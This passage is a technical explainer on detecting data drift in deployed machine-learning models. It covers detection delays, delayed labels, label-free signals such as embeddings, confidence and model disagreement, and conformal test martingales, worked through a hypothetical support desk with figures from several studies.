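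Checking in batches also lengthens the window. He and colleagues compared their router with one that measured every host at fixed intervals and ignored the results in between. This periodic router sent 3.7% of queries to a host below the required accuracy when it measured every 100 queries, and 38.6% when it measured every 1,600. When they added the continuous monitor to it, the share fell to between 0.3% and 0.5% in the tests where a previously good host deteriorated. Similarly, a company that reviews its sample every Friday doesn't count a Monday error until four days later.

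### Dilution

A change often affects only part of the traffic. Suppose the new returns policy affects a fifth of the desk's answers. The error rate on those answers rises to 30% and the rest stay at 5%, so the overall rate rises only to 10%. The divergence is then 0.0207 instead of 0.324, and the delay is 446 labelled answers instead of 28.

| New overall error rate | Divergence D | Labelled answers before the alarm | Time at 100 checks a day | Wrong answers sent | Of which above the usual 5% |
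|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.830 | 11 | 2.7 hours | 277 | 250 |
| 30% | 0.324 | 28 | 6.8 hours | 427 | 356 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 16 hours | 659 | 494 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 | 4.5 days | 2,230 | 1,115 |
| 7% | 0.0038 | 2,446 | 24 days | 8,560 | 2,450 |

More wrong answers go out before the alarm when the change is milder. For a small rise Δ in the error rate, D is roughly Δ²/[2p(1 − p)], an approximation that He and colleagues also give. Halving the rise therefore makes the delay about four times as long but only halves the number of extra errors per day, so the total number of extra errors before the alarm about doubles.

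The table also assumes that the company has tuned CUSUM to the right new error rate, which it can't know in advance. If CUSUM is tuned to 30% but the true rate is 10%, its sum falls by an average of 0.10 per labelled answer, as if nothing had changed. It then raises an alarm only when errors happen to cluster, which takes about 1,300 labelled answers on average. The sum drifts down in this way at any true error rate below 14.6%. A CUSUM tuned to 10% detects the mild change after 446 labelled answers and the jump to 30% after 54. Tuning to the smallest change that matters is the better choice for the desk, since it takes 26 more labelled answers to detect the severe change but over 800 fewer to detect the mild one. Other detectors don't need the two distributions in advance, but they generally take longer to detect a change.

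The company can also undo the dilution by monitoring topics separately. If it divides the traffic into five equal topics, each receives 20 checks a day. A CUSUM on returns alone needs the usual 28 labelled answers, which takes 1.4 days instead of 4.5 and reduces the total number of wrong answers from 2,230 to about 710. The threshold can stay the same because each of the five detectors raises a false alarm once in 10,000 labelled answers on its own topic, so together they still raise one per 10,000 labelled answers. This works only if the change follows the company's division into topics. A change that affects a fifth of every topic stays as diluted as it was.

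### Waiting for labels

Support desk staff can mark a reply right or wrong within minutes, but in other settings the correct answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision and that consumer credit outcomes take 12 to 36 months. A detector that relies on labels can't raise an alarm during that time, however large the change.

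*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates this with a detector for a mental-health classifier. The detector raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, lagged by several simulation steps when labels were a week late, and never came when they were a month late. The last result is largely due to the set-up, because a month corresponds to 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

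Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured the effect of delay using data from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where a model classifies transactions as accepted or refused. The correct label arrives about 10 days later, and a retrained model needs another 28 days of checks before it goes live. The data covered 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years. They could not use the bank's production model, so they built a similar one, a random forest of 100 decision trees trained on 400,000 transactions. They then compared many rules for when to retrain it, some on a fixed schedule and others triggered by a drift detector. Each new model became available only after both delays had passed.

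Simonetto and colleagues scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The best strategy reached 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. They estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this drop corresponds to roughly 1,100. They also report that ignoring the delays overstates how well drift detectors limit performance loss by up to 39.86%, and that the best detector without delays was no longer the best once delays were included.

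The loss was small because the old model remained usable. Without retraining, its score started at 0.5595 and stayed between 0.5169 and 0.6099 over the following years. But if an abrupt change made the model stop working, it would still decide all of the roughly 20,000 transactions that pass through the system in 38 days. The study also measures how soon a better model can take over. A company that only wants to stop automatic answering can skip the 28 days of checks, so it waits for the 10-day label delay plus the detection delay.

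A second dataset contained electricity records taken every half hour over 943 days, and the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall. With the bank's delays, no retraining strategy did better than keeping the original model. When labels took one day and deployment took nine, strategies triggered by prediction errors did better if they retrained at least 12 times.

Faster labels don't always improve results, however. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a policy that can retrain a model, alert staff or return to an earlier version. Reducing the label delay from 800 to 200 raised the policy's net utility by 2,447 on one set of data streams, and eliminating it raised utility by 1,796. On a stream called INSECTS, eliminating the delay lowered utility by 21,179. These figures depend on both when the alarm comes and what the policy does next, so they don't contradict the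 count above. They suggest that a company should test its response to an alarm before it pays for faster labels.

One way to avoid the wait is to have another model judge all 5,000 daily replies, which it could do within seconds. If this judge misses 70% of the wrong answers both before and after the change, the error rate it reports rises from 1.5% to 9%. CUSUM then needs about 103 judged answers to detect the change. About 31 of those are wrong, compared with 427 wrong answers under a 2% check by staff.

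This calculation requires the judge to be equally lenient before and after the change. This would not hold if the returns policy changed and the judge kept applying the old one, because it would then approve every outdated reply. A simulation by He and colleagues used a judge that was lenient only towards the host that was about to deteriorate. The share of queries sent to a host below the required accuracy was 2.4% when the judge passed 50% of the deteriorating host's wrong answers, and 37.4% when it passed 90%. Test queries with known answers and an independent check of 5% of the traffic reduced these figures to 1.1% and 7.1%. The desk could likewise let a model judge every reply and have staff check a small random sample. Rejections by a gate that screens out unfamiliar inputs are another early signal, since the company can count them without waiting for labels.

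### The error rate over the long run

The damage from undetected windows depends on how often the data change. Suppose a change comes every T days, the desk stops at the alarm, and it resumes at the old error rate after recalibration. If T counts only days on which the system answers, the long-run error rate is

p + (q − p) × (length of the undetected window) / T.

For jumps from 5% to 30% and a 2% check, this gives:

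| Time between changes | Immediate labels | Labels 1 day late | Labels 10 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| 90 days | 5.1% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| 365 days | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Frequent mild changes can cause more errors than frequent severe ones. When labels arrive immediately, a monthly rise in the error rate to 10% produces a long-run rate of 5.7%, compared with 5.2% for a monthly rise to 30%.

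A desk that runs exactly at its limit of α = 5% exceeds it in the long run however rare the changes are. To stay within the limit, it needs a lower error rate in normal periods, and the changes must be at least

T ≥ (length of the undetected window) × (q − p) / (α − p)

days apart. With a normal error rate of 4% and labels one day late, the window lasts 1.28 days and the minimum is about 33 days. If labels take 10 days, the changes have to be at least 267 days apart.

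## Which changes can be noticed before the correct answers are known?

Staff can check only a sample of replies, but the company can monitor all 6,250 daily messages as they arrive. It can compare each message with older ones, record the model's confidence, count how often the model picks each reply, and ask a second model for its choice. These measurements don't require the correct answers, but each misses some kinds of shift.

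### What the company can measure without labels

A language model turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The company can store the embeddings of old messages and measure how far each new message lies from the nearest old ones. This distance rises when customers ask about an unfamiliar product, but not when a courier strike multiplies the parcel questions, because each of those questions still has close neighbours in the old data.

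Confidence falls when new messages leave the model undecided, but a model can also be confident about inputs unlike any it has seen. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) studied a small network that classifies internet traffic as normal or as one of several attack families. On the dataset CIC-IDS2017, the network was trained seven times, each time without one family, and then tested on that family. Its median confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven families. On average, it classified 94.5% of the unseen attacks as normal traffic, although two of the families had no more than five test examples. Confidence was more useful on another dataset, UNSW-NB15, where it fell below 0.5 for an average of 37.5% of the unseen attacks.

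The mix of predicted labels is the share of messages for which the model picks each reply. Suppose the model recognises 95% of parcel questions and mistakes 2% of other messages for them. When parcel questions make up 10% of all messages, the model picks the parcel reply for

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 2% = 11.3%

of messages. If a strike raises their true share to 50%, this figure rises to 48.5%. The company can also run the calculation backwards to estimate the new share: (48.5% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 50%.

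A poor model weakens this signal. If it recognised only half of the parcel questions and mistook 30% of other messages for them, the same strike would raise the predicted share only from 32% to 40%. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses classifier scores to detect changes in how common dengue fever is, and it likewise describes the classifier's quality as a likely limit on the detector's performance.

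The backwards calculation also assumes that messages of each type look as they did before, so a new class can make its estimates badly wrong. During one period in Santillana's data, attacks made up 55.5% of the traffic, but the estimates never exceeded 4%. Those attacks were port scans, a family missing from the training data.

The fourth signal is disagreement between models. Two models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar messages and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement doesn't rise when both make the same mistake, which may happen often. Rao and Callison-Burch, whom Saeed and colleagues cite, found that decision models and language models used as judges make mistakes on the same items.

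### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

Suppose 1,250 of the desk's 5,000 daily answers tell customers that they can still return items bought two to four weeks ago. When the return period drops from 30 days to 14, the messages and answers stay the same, but these 1,250 answers become wrong, which raises the error rate from 5% to 30%.

Let X be a message, and let S(X) be everything the company can calculate from it without the correct answer, including its embedding, the model's confidence and choice, and the choices of any other models. The new policy changes P(Y given X), but it doesn't change P(X) or the way the company calculates S(X). The stream of measurements S(X₁), S(X₂), … therefore has the same distribution as it would have had without the change. For any alarm rule that uses only these measurements,

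P(alarm | policy changed) = P(alarm | policy unchanged).

A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days will also raise an alarm on 5% of days after the change, by coincidence. Making it more sensitive increases both rates equally, and adding more label-free signals doesn't help because S(X) already includes them.

A real policy change may later become noticeable in the inputs, as customers who received wrong replies complain and others read about the new policy and ask about it. The shift is then no longer a pure concept shift, but wrong replies have already gone out by that time.

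Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that detectors for this kind of change usually require correct answers. Having those answers simplifies the statistical problem, because the detector only has to track a single error rate instead of comparing whole images or texts.

### How quickly do the signals react to other shifts?

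In the SHIFT-JEV study, Saeed and colleagues tested label-free signals on simulated streams. They ran 50 streams for each shifted environment, each with 200 normal items followed by 200 items from that environment. They applied CUSUM to several measurements of each decision and compared how often each label was predicted in a window of 50 items with its usual frequency. They set each alarm threshold by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift would raise an alarm.

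The table shows the share of streams in which each detector found the shift and, in brackets, the average delay in items. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-0.6B and the second is for Qwen3-4B.

| Signal | New subject matter | New classes | Label shift | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97% (12) / 98% (11) | 98% (7) / 98% (6) | 0% / 0% | 1% (90) / 0% | 6% / 5% |
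| Highest probability | 98% (6) / 97% (22) | 98% (11) / 94% (70) | 0% / 0% | 34% (81) / 8% (88) | 2% / 5% |
| Entropy | 33% (19) / 6% (103) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% (88) / 5% (110) | 4% / 4% |
| Learned risk score | 99% (6) / 97% (13) | 100% (7) / 98% (2) | 0% / 0% | 36% (57) / 20% (99) | 7% / 3% |
| Mix of predicted labels | 97% (10) / 94% (10) | 94% (10) / 98% (10) | 95% (37) / 99% (36) | 70% (96) / 64% (89) | 6% / 10% |

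The better detectors found new subject matter and new classes within about 2 to 13 items. Every signal based on confidence or embeddings missed the label shift, in which some news topics became much more common than others. Each news item still resembled earlier ones, and the model's confidence did not change. Only the test on predicted labels found this shift, after about 36 items. It still found the shift in 80% and 86% of streams when only half of the later items came from the shifted environment.

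At the desk, 36 messages arrive in about eight minutes. The system would answer roughly 29 of them and, at an error rate of 30%, get about nine wrong, compared with 427 when staff check 2% of replies. But these detectors raise false alarms far more often. If the streams without a shift were also 400 items long, the desk would get one or two false alarms a day at the label test's false-alarm rates of 6% and 10%. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that their method of setting the thresholds was somewhat optimistic.

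Some of the delays may also be shorter than a company would see in practice. The normal tasks had only a few options, while the shifted ones had up to 77, and a longer list of options tends to lower the highest probability. The learned risk score also uses the number of options directly. A detector at the desk wouldn't have this clue, because the desk's list of replies doesn't grow when its customers change. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, did much worse, perhaps because Saeed and colleagues normalised it. The number of options can't explain everything, though, because one of the three environments with new subject matter was a set of exam questions with four options, and a detector that missed those could not have averaged 97%.

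The last type of shift corresponds to the company editing its standard replies. The distance signal missed it because Saeed and colleagues calculated the embeddings from the input text, without the options. The label test did best here too, but it needed about 90 items and missed the shift in roughly a third of the streams.

### Can disagreement separate harmful shifts from harmless ones?

The test reliably detected the label shift, but the shift reduced accuracy little or not at all. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B was more accurate on the unbalanced news than on the original tasks, and Qwen3-4B was about four points less accurate on the most unbalanced version. A company that stopped automatic answering after every detected shift would therefore sometimes stop unnecessarily. Disagreement-based monitoring is designed to avoid this by detecting only shifts that reduce a model's accuracy.

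Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) proposed Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Detectron trains extra classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the new inputs. If they can disagree unusually often, the training data don't determine the answers for those inputs. The method needs the original training data and further training each time it runs.

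Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, introduced D3M, which avoids both. It works in three steps:

1. The company trains a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each reply, instead of one fixed set of scores. The average prediction serves as the model's answer.
2. It takes a random batch of old messages that the model never saw in training and draws many alternative sets of answers from the last layer. It counts how often each set differs from the model's own answers and records the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this for many batches shows which rates are normal.
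3. It calculates the same number for an equally large batch of new messages, and raises an alarm if the result is among the highest 10%, say, of the old values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that reduce accuracy: heart-disease patients from other hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs called CIFAR-10.1, and tissue slides from other hospitals. These are the shares of shifts that several methods detected from 50 new inputs, with the permitted false-alarm rate set to 10%:

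| Detector | What it uses | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Disagreement | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | Disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance from familiar inputs | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Black-box shift detection | The model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier two-sample test | A classifier that separates old from new inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |

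The model got worse on CIFAR-10.1, but the distance method and the classifier test raised alarms less often than the permitted false-alarm rate. The disagreement methods usually detected the decline. However, D3M was unreliable on the heart-disease data, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe this variability as a shortcoming.

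Nguyen and colleagues tested harmless shifts using hospital records and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years. The records changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. They report that distance-based detectors raised many alarms over these years, while D3M raised few. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, performance fell clearly, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share of old patients grew. The other methods also detected this shift, so D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer alarms when the shift was harmless.

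The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule for correct answers stays the same, so it excludes concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version for two-way classification that searches all models with a low error rate on old data. If the true rule is one of these models, a harmful shift must increase the deployed model's disagreement with at least one of them, because the deployed model's errors are its disagreements with the true rule.

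Increased disagreement doesn't by itself prove a higher error rate, since alternative models can also diverge on messages that the deployed model answers correctly. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which it would. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is the model's error rate on old data. But no shift can meet this condition, because the probability that two given models disagree can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ. Their guarantee against false alarms also covers only shifts that don't increase disagreement, and a harmless shift can increase it. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes mainly from the hospital experiment.

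The desk could not add D3M in its current form to a model it controls through prompts, because the method needs a special last layer. Nguyen and colleagues say a version for such models is still in progress.

### Why a negative drift test proves nothing

Jang and colleagues detect shifts by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from randomly chosen old ones. The classifier guesses whether each input is recent or old before training on it, so its accuracy is a fair test. If the inputs haven't changed, it will be right half the time on average, however good it is. Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore shows that the inputs have changed.

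The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. Let A be the set of messages that the classifier calls new. With equal numbers of old and new messages, its error rate is

e = ½ [P_old(A) + 1 − P_new(A)].

The difference P_new(A) − P_old(A) is at most the total variation distance d, so e is at least (1 − d)/2. Rearranged,

d ≥ 1 − 2e.

After the courier strike, a classifier that calls every parcel question new and everything else old would have an error rate of ½ (10% + 50%) = 30%, so d is at least 0.4. The measure d detects this label shift because it compares the whole mix of messages, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance is measured for each message separately.

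The formula gives only a lower limit on d. As Santillana points out, a classifier's failure to separate old data from new doesn't show that d is small, because a better classifier might succeed. Jang and colleagues can put an upper limit on the rate of missed shifts only by assuming that their classifier does better than chance.

Even the best possible classifier can miss a shift if there are too few messages. With 50 old and 50 new ones, it needs 61 correct guesses out of 100 to rule out an accuracy of 50% at the 5% significance level. If d is 0.1, it is right 55% of the time and gets 61 or more correct in only about 13% of tests. Yet a shift of this size could raise the desk's selective risk by as much as 12.5 percentage points. To keep relying on its guarantee, the company would need an upper limit on d, which a drift test can't provide.

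A positive test doesn't prove harm either. Santillana measured drift in a stream of computer programs that a model classified as malicious or harmless. Over twelve weeks, the test gave lower bounds of 0.15 to 0.24 on the total variation distance, but the weekly coverage of prediction sets with a 90% target stayed between 89.5% and 93.5%.

The table shows how each signal would respond at the desk:

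| Kind of shift | Distance from familiar messages | Confidence | Mix of predicted labels | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, such as new business customers | Rises if their messages look different | Falls if the model is less certain | Changes if they need different replies | Rises if the old data don't settle the answers |
| Label shift, such as a courier strike | Stays about the same | Stays about the same unless the model finds the common topic easier or harder | Changes if the model can recognise the topic | Stays about the same unless the models often disagree on the topic |
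| New class, such as a new product | Rises if the messages look unfamiliar | Often falls, but can stay near 100% | Changes if the model assigns the messages to a few replies | Rises unless the models make the same mistake |
| Edited list of replies | Unchanged | Sometimes falls | Often changes, but slowly | Can rise if the models react differently |
| Pure concept shift, such as a new returns policy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

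## How are drift alarms raised, and why are they sometimes late or false?

The company needs a rule for how much change in any of these signals should raise an alarm. CUSUM is one such rule, but it works best when the company knows the distributions before and after the change. An ordinary significance test doesn't need that knowledge, but repeating it causes false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a company that tests daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get an alarm within a year even if nothing changes.

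A conformal test martingale avoids both problems. It requires only that the data be exchangeable until the distribution shifts, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### Betting against exchangeability

Suppose the company monitors how far each message lies from its nearest old messages. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as a gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable.

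1. The monitor ranks the new distance among all distances so far. The p-value is roughly the share of them that are lower. If a message lies farther out than 727 of 750 earlier ones, p = (727 + u)/751, or about 0.97, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other.
2. Before seeing p, the gambler chooses a bet η between −2 and 2, using only earlier p-values. A positive bet wins if p is above 0.5 and a negative one wins if it is below.
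3. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + η(p − 0.5).
4. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α. In this section, α is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, not the error limit on answers. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

Here is a short sequence with a constant bet of η = 1.5, in which the company launches a new product after the fourth message:

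| Message | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.715 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.360 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.430 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.120 | 0.47 |
| 5 (after the launch) | 0.97 | 1.705 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.615 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.735 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1.300 | 2.91 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 1.690 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.660 | 8.16 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 1.720 | 14.03 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 1.675 | 23.51 (alarm) |

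The alarm comes eight messages after the launch. One in twenty ordinary messages has a p-value of 0.95 or more, so no single message is remarkable, but a run of such values is very unlikely under exchangeability.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms. While p is uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1 for any bet, so no strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. If many gamblers each stopped on reaching 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their wealth alone would bring the group's average above 1, which is impossible. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%.

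This is a stricter promise than CUSUM's, which allows false alarms as long as they are far enough apart on average.

### When new data enter the reference set

The standard method ranks each new message against a reference set, then adds it to that set. After a change, the set fills up with changed messages, so later ones start to look normal.

Suppose every message after the change lies farther out than all 750 old ones. The first has a p-value close to 1. After 750 changed messages, half of the reference set is new, and the average p-value has fallen to 0.75. After a full day (6,250 messages), it is about 0.55. A gambler who hasn't reached the threshold by then will gain little from further bets. Shaer and colleagues point out that the standard method is not generally guaranteed to ever detect a given shift.

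Their remedy is to rank every new message against the same fixed set of old ones. A naive version breaks the limit on false alarms, because a finite reference set is never perfectly representative. If the 750 old distances happen to be slightly low, new messages will have an average p-value of perhaps 0.52, rather than 0.5, for as long as the monitor runs. The gambler's winnings will eventually grow large enough to raise an alarm even though nothing has changed.

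Shaer and colleagues correct for this by charging a fee on every bet:

multiplier = 1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε.

Here ε is a margin for how far the ranks in the reference set may be from the true ones. A standard formula for it is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the size of the reference set and δ is the chance that the margin is too small. With 750 old messages and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.05. The total probability of a false alarm is then at most 9.75%, which is 5% from the betting plus 4.75% from an unlucky reference set. In experiments, the corrected monitor was faster than the standard one when the reference set had more than about 500 samples.

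The fee also makes small shifts undetectable. The gambler can profit only if the average p-value after the change differs from 0.5 by more than 0.05. Even with a perfectly representative reference set, a shift with a total variation distance of 0.05 can't move the average that far, but it could raise the desk's selective risk from 5% to 11.25% in the worst case. Halving the fee takes a reference set with four times as many messages.

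### Wealth lost in quiet periods

While nothing changes, the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 because a few very lucky sequences keep it up, but most gamblers lose nearly everything. With the constant bet of 1.5 from the table, wealth falls by about 11% per message in a typical quiet period. After the launch it grew by about 63% per message, so it takes about one message after the change to win back the loss from four quiet ones. One quiet day at the desk would delay the alarm by about 1,480 messages, or almost six hours.

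Practical monitors adjust their bets, which reduces the losses but doesn't eliminate them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the effect of these losses on the fixed-reference monitor of Shaer and colleagues, which learns its bets from past p-values and sets very small bets to zero. They drew scores from a bell curve, then raised its centre by one standard deviation. Over 100 runs, the median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216, nine times as long, when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

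Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial wealth among all possible starting times. The gambler holds each share in cash until its starting time, then begins betting with it. The share that starts right after the change has lost nothing, however long the quiet period lasted.

The drawback is that later shares are small. After 4,000 quiet messages, the next share is about 1/400,000 of the initial wealth, so it must grow by a factor of eight million to reach 20. Because growth is exponential, this takes only about 32 messages at the rate in the table, not counting any extra messages needed to learn which way to bet. The constant bet would need about 950.

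In the experiments, this monitor's delay rose by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. With the bell curves above and 4,000 normal observations, it detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the older monitor. Liu and colleagues also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty on a stream of photographs that suddenly became corrupted. After 8,000 clean photographs, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older monitor. The method's only settings to tune are the permitted false-alarm probabilities.

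If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α, a detector has to become more cautious over time, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that its detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift. A detector that only limits how often false alarms occur, such as CUSUM, avoids this growth. It is probably the better choice for a support desk that can tolerate a false alarm every few months.

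Martingales can also provide this weaker guarantee, but the usual constructions may be slow. In simulations with a change in the mean, *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reported delays similar to those of detectors with imprecise information about both distributions. However, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the delay of standard methods can grow with the square root of the average run length γ instead of its logarithm. For γ = 10,000, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2. The paper also constructs detectors whose delay approaches the bound ln(γ)/D for large γ without knowing either distribution.

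### PITMonitor and changes that start small

Farran's PITMonitor is a martingale for models that predict a full probability distribution, such as a range of possible temperatures. For each outcome, it calculates the probability that the model had assigned to values no higher than that outcome. If these probabilities start to follow a different pattern, the model's calibration has changed. Like the monitor of Liu and colleagues, PITMonitor spreads its wealth over possible starting times, but it ranks new values against a growing reference set.

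Farran tested it on 10,000 synthetic streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts the length of the window it examines, was the strongest alternative:

| Kind of drift | Mean delay, PITMonitor | Mean delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, everywhere | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, everywhere | 189 | 27 |
| Abrupt in a small region, then expanding in steps | 1,919 | 115 |

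Farran attributes the delay of 1,919 to the drift being weak in its early phases, when only part of the input space has changed. The same dilution slows a CUSUM on the desk's overall error rate. The growing reference set may add to the delay, because early changed data have time to blend into it before the drift becomes strong. The quiet period can't explain the delay, since it was equally long in all three tests.

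PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit. ADWIN raised one in only 0.9%, although it has no guarantee for the whole stream. PITMonitor's guarantee therefore brought no visible benefit over ADWIN on this benchmark. Four of the other six detectors, all run at their default settings, raised an alarm before the change in about 90% of streams or more.

### Monitoring the error rate itself

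The monitors so far react to any change in the distribution of a score, including harmless ones. PITMonitor can even raise an alarm because the model has become better calibrated. If labels are available, the company can instead bet directly against the claim that the error rate is within its limit. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, multiply wealth after each labelled answer by

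1 + λ(z − 0.05),

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, 0.05 is the error limit, and λ is a bet between 0 and 20. As long as the error rate is at most 5%, the average multiplier is at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. The inputs can change in any way without affecting this.

At the desk, the best constant bet for detecting a jump in the error rate to 30% is λ = 5.26. A wrong reply multiplies wealth by 6 and a right one by 0.74. CUSUM's scores are the logarithms of these two factors, so this monitor is a CUSUM that never restarts from zero. If the error rate jumps on the first day, wealth reaches 20 after about nine labelled answers, but if the jump follows a long period with few errors, it takes far more.

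Timans and colleagues instead set λ from recent errors, making it zero whenever the recent error rate is within the limit. This reduces the losses in quiet periods, but their bound on the delay still grows with the time before the change. They trained a model on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection of satellite photographs and tested the method on the last five. The method detected violations faster than the other monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the average error so far with the limit was sometimes faster but caused false alarms.

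According to Timans and colleagues, an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) monitors the average error rate since the start of the stream. It also ignores harmless changes, but good early results can hide a recent rise in errors. If the desk had a 4% error rate for 60 days and then jumped to 30%, the average would take 2.4 days to pass 5%, and about 3,600 wrong replies would have gone out by then. Timans and colleagues instead test the current error rate at each step.

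Both methods have to wait for labels, but unlike label-free monitors they can detect the new returns policy.

### Separating mild shifts from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two martingales. One uses only the inputs and detects covariate shift. The other uses labelled data and measures how badly the model's predictions fit the correct answers.

When the first martingale detects a change in the inputs, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data for the second. Suppose the share of business customers at the desk rises from 10% to 30%. Each old business message then counts three times as much as before, and every other old message counts 0.78 times as much. If business messages are harder but the model handles each kind as well as it used to, the reweighted p-values are uniform again and the second martingale stays low. If the second martingale grows anyway,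 the change is too severe for reweighting or the correct answers have changed.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which a model predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age:

| Change | Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a group the model knows well | Detects a shift | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
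| Patients much older than those in the training data | Detects a shift | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| A new microbe that is especially severe in children | Detects nothing | Alarm | Concept shift |

This goes further than the disagreement methods, which must assume that the correct answers stay the same. But WATCH needs labels, and its guarantee against false alarms depends on estimated weights, which are much harder to estimate for long customer messages than for a single input variable. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a necessary assumption from the theory. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say the experimental results are unaffected.

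### Alarms on every clean forecast stream

All the guarantees for conformal martingales depend on exchangeability before the change. Two related 2026 studies tested monitors on real forecast errors, which may never be exchangeable.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran three forecasting models on five public data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A second algorithm corrected the forecasts as new data came in, and a conformal martingale monitored its errors. Across three versions of the system and three random seeds, all 135 runs without artificially corrupted data raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 per run. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, report the same count and investigate the cause. The two studies share authors, models and data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

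These are the main results for a 5% limit. The last column shows how many runs with an alarm Ville's inequality would allow on average, if it applied:

| What the monitor received | Runs with an alarm | Allowed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on real streams | 135 of 135 | 7 |
| Independent random scores | at most 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Errors of the whole system on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 | 3 |
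| Errors on real streams, textbook martingale | 180 of 180 | 9 |
| Synthetic errors with separate labels, textbook martingale | 2 or 3 of 60 | 3 |
| Synthetic errors with overlapping labels, textbook martingale | 58 or 59 of 60 | 3 |

The first result alone doesn't prove that the alarms were false. "Clean" means only that nobody had corrupted the data, and Han and Qu don't claim that the real streams were free of drift. The 135 runs also reuse the same five streams. The synthetic tests are stronger evidence of false alarms because their data had no drift.

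The last two rows isolate one cause, the overlap between forecasts. At every time step, the models forecast the next 96 steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are later compared with. One unexpected value therefore affects 96 scores in a row. Under the simple conditions of the synthetic test, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 95/96, and scores 48 steps apart still have a correlation of one half. After one high score, the gambler bets on more high scores and wins dozens of times because of the same unexpected value.

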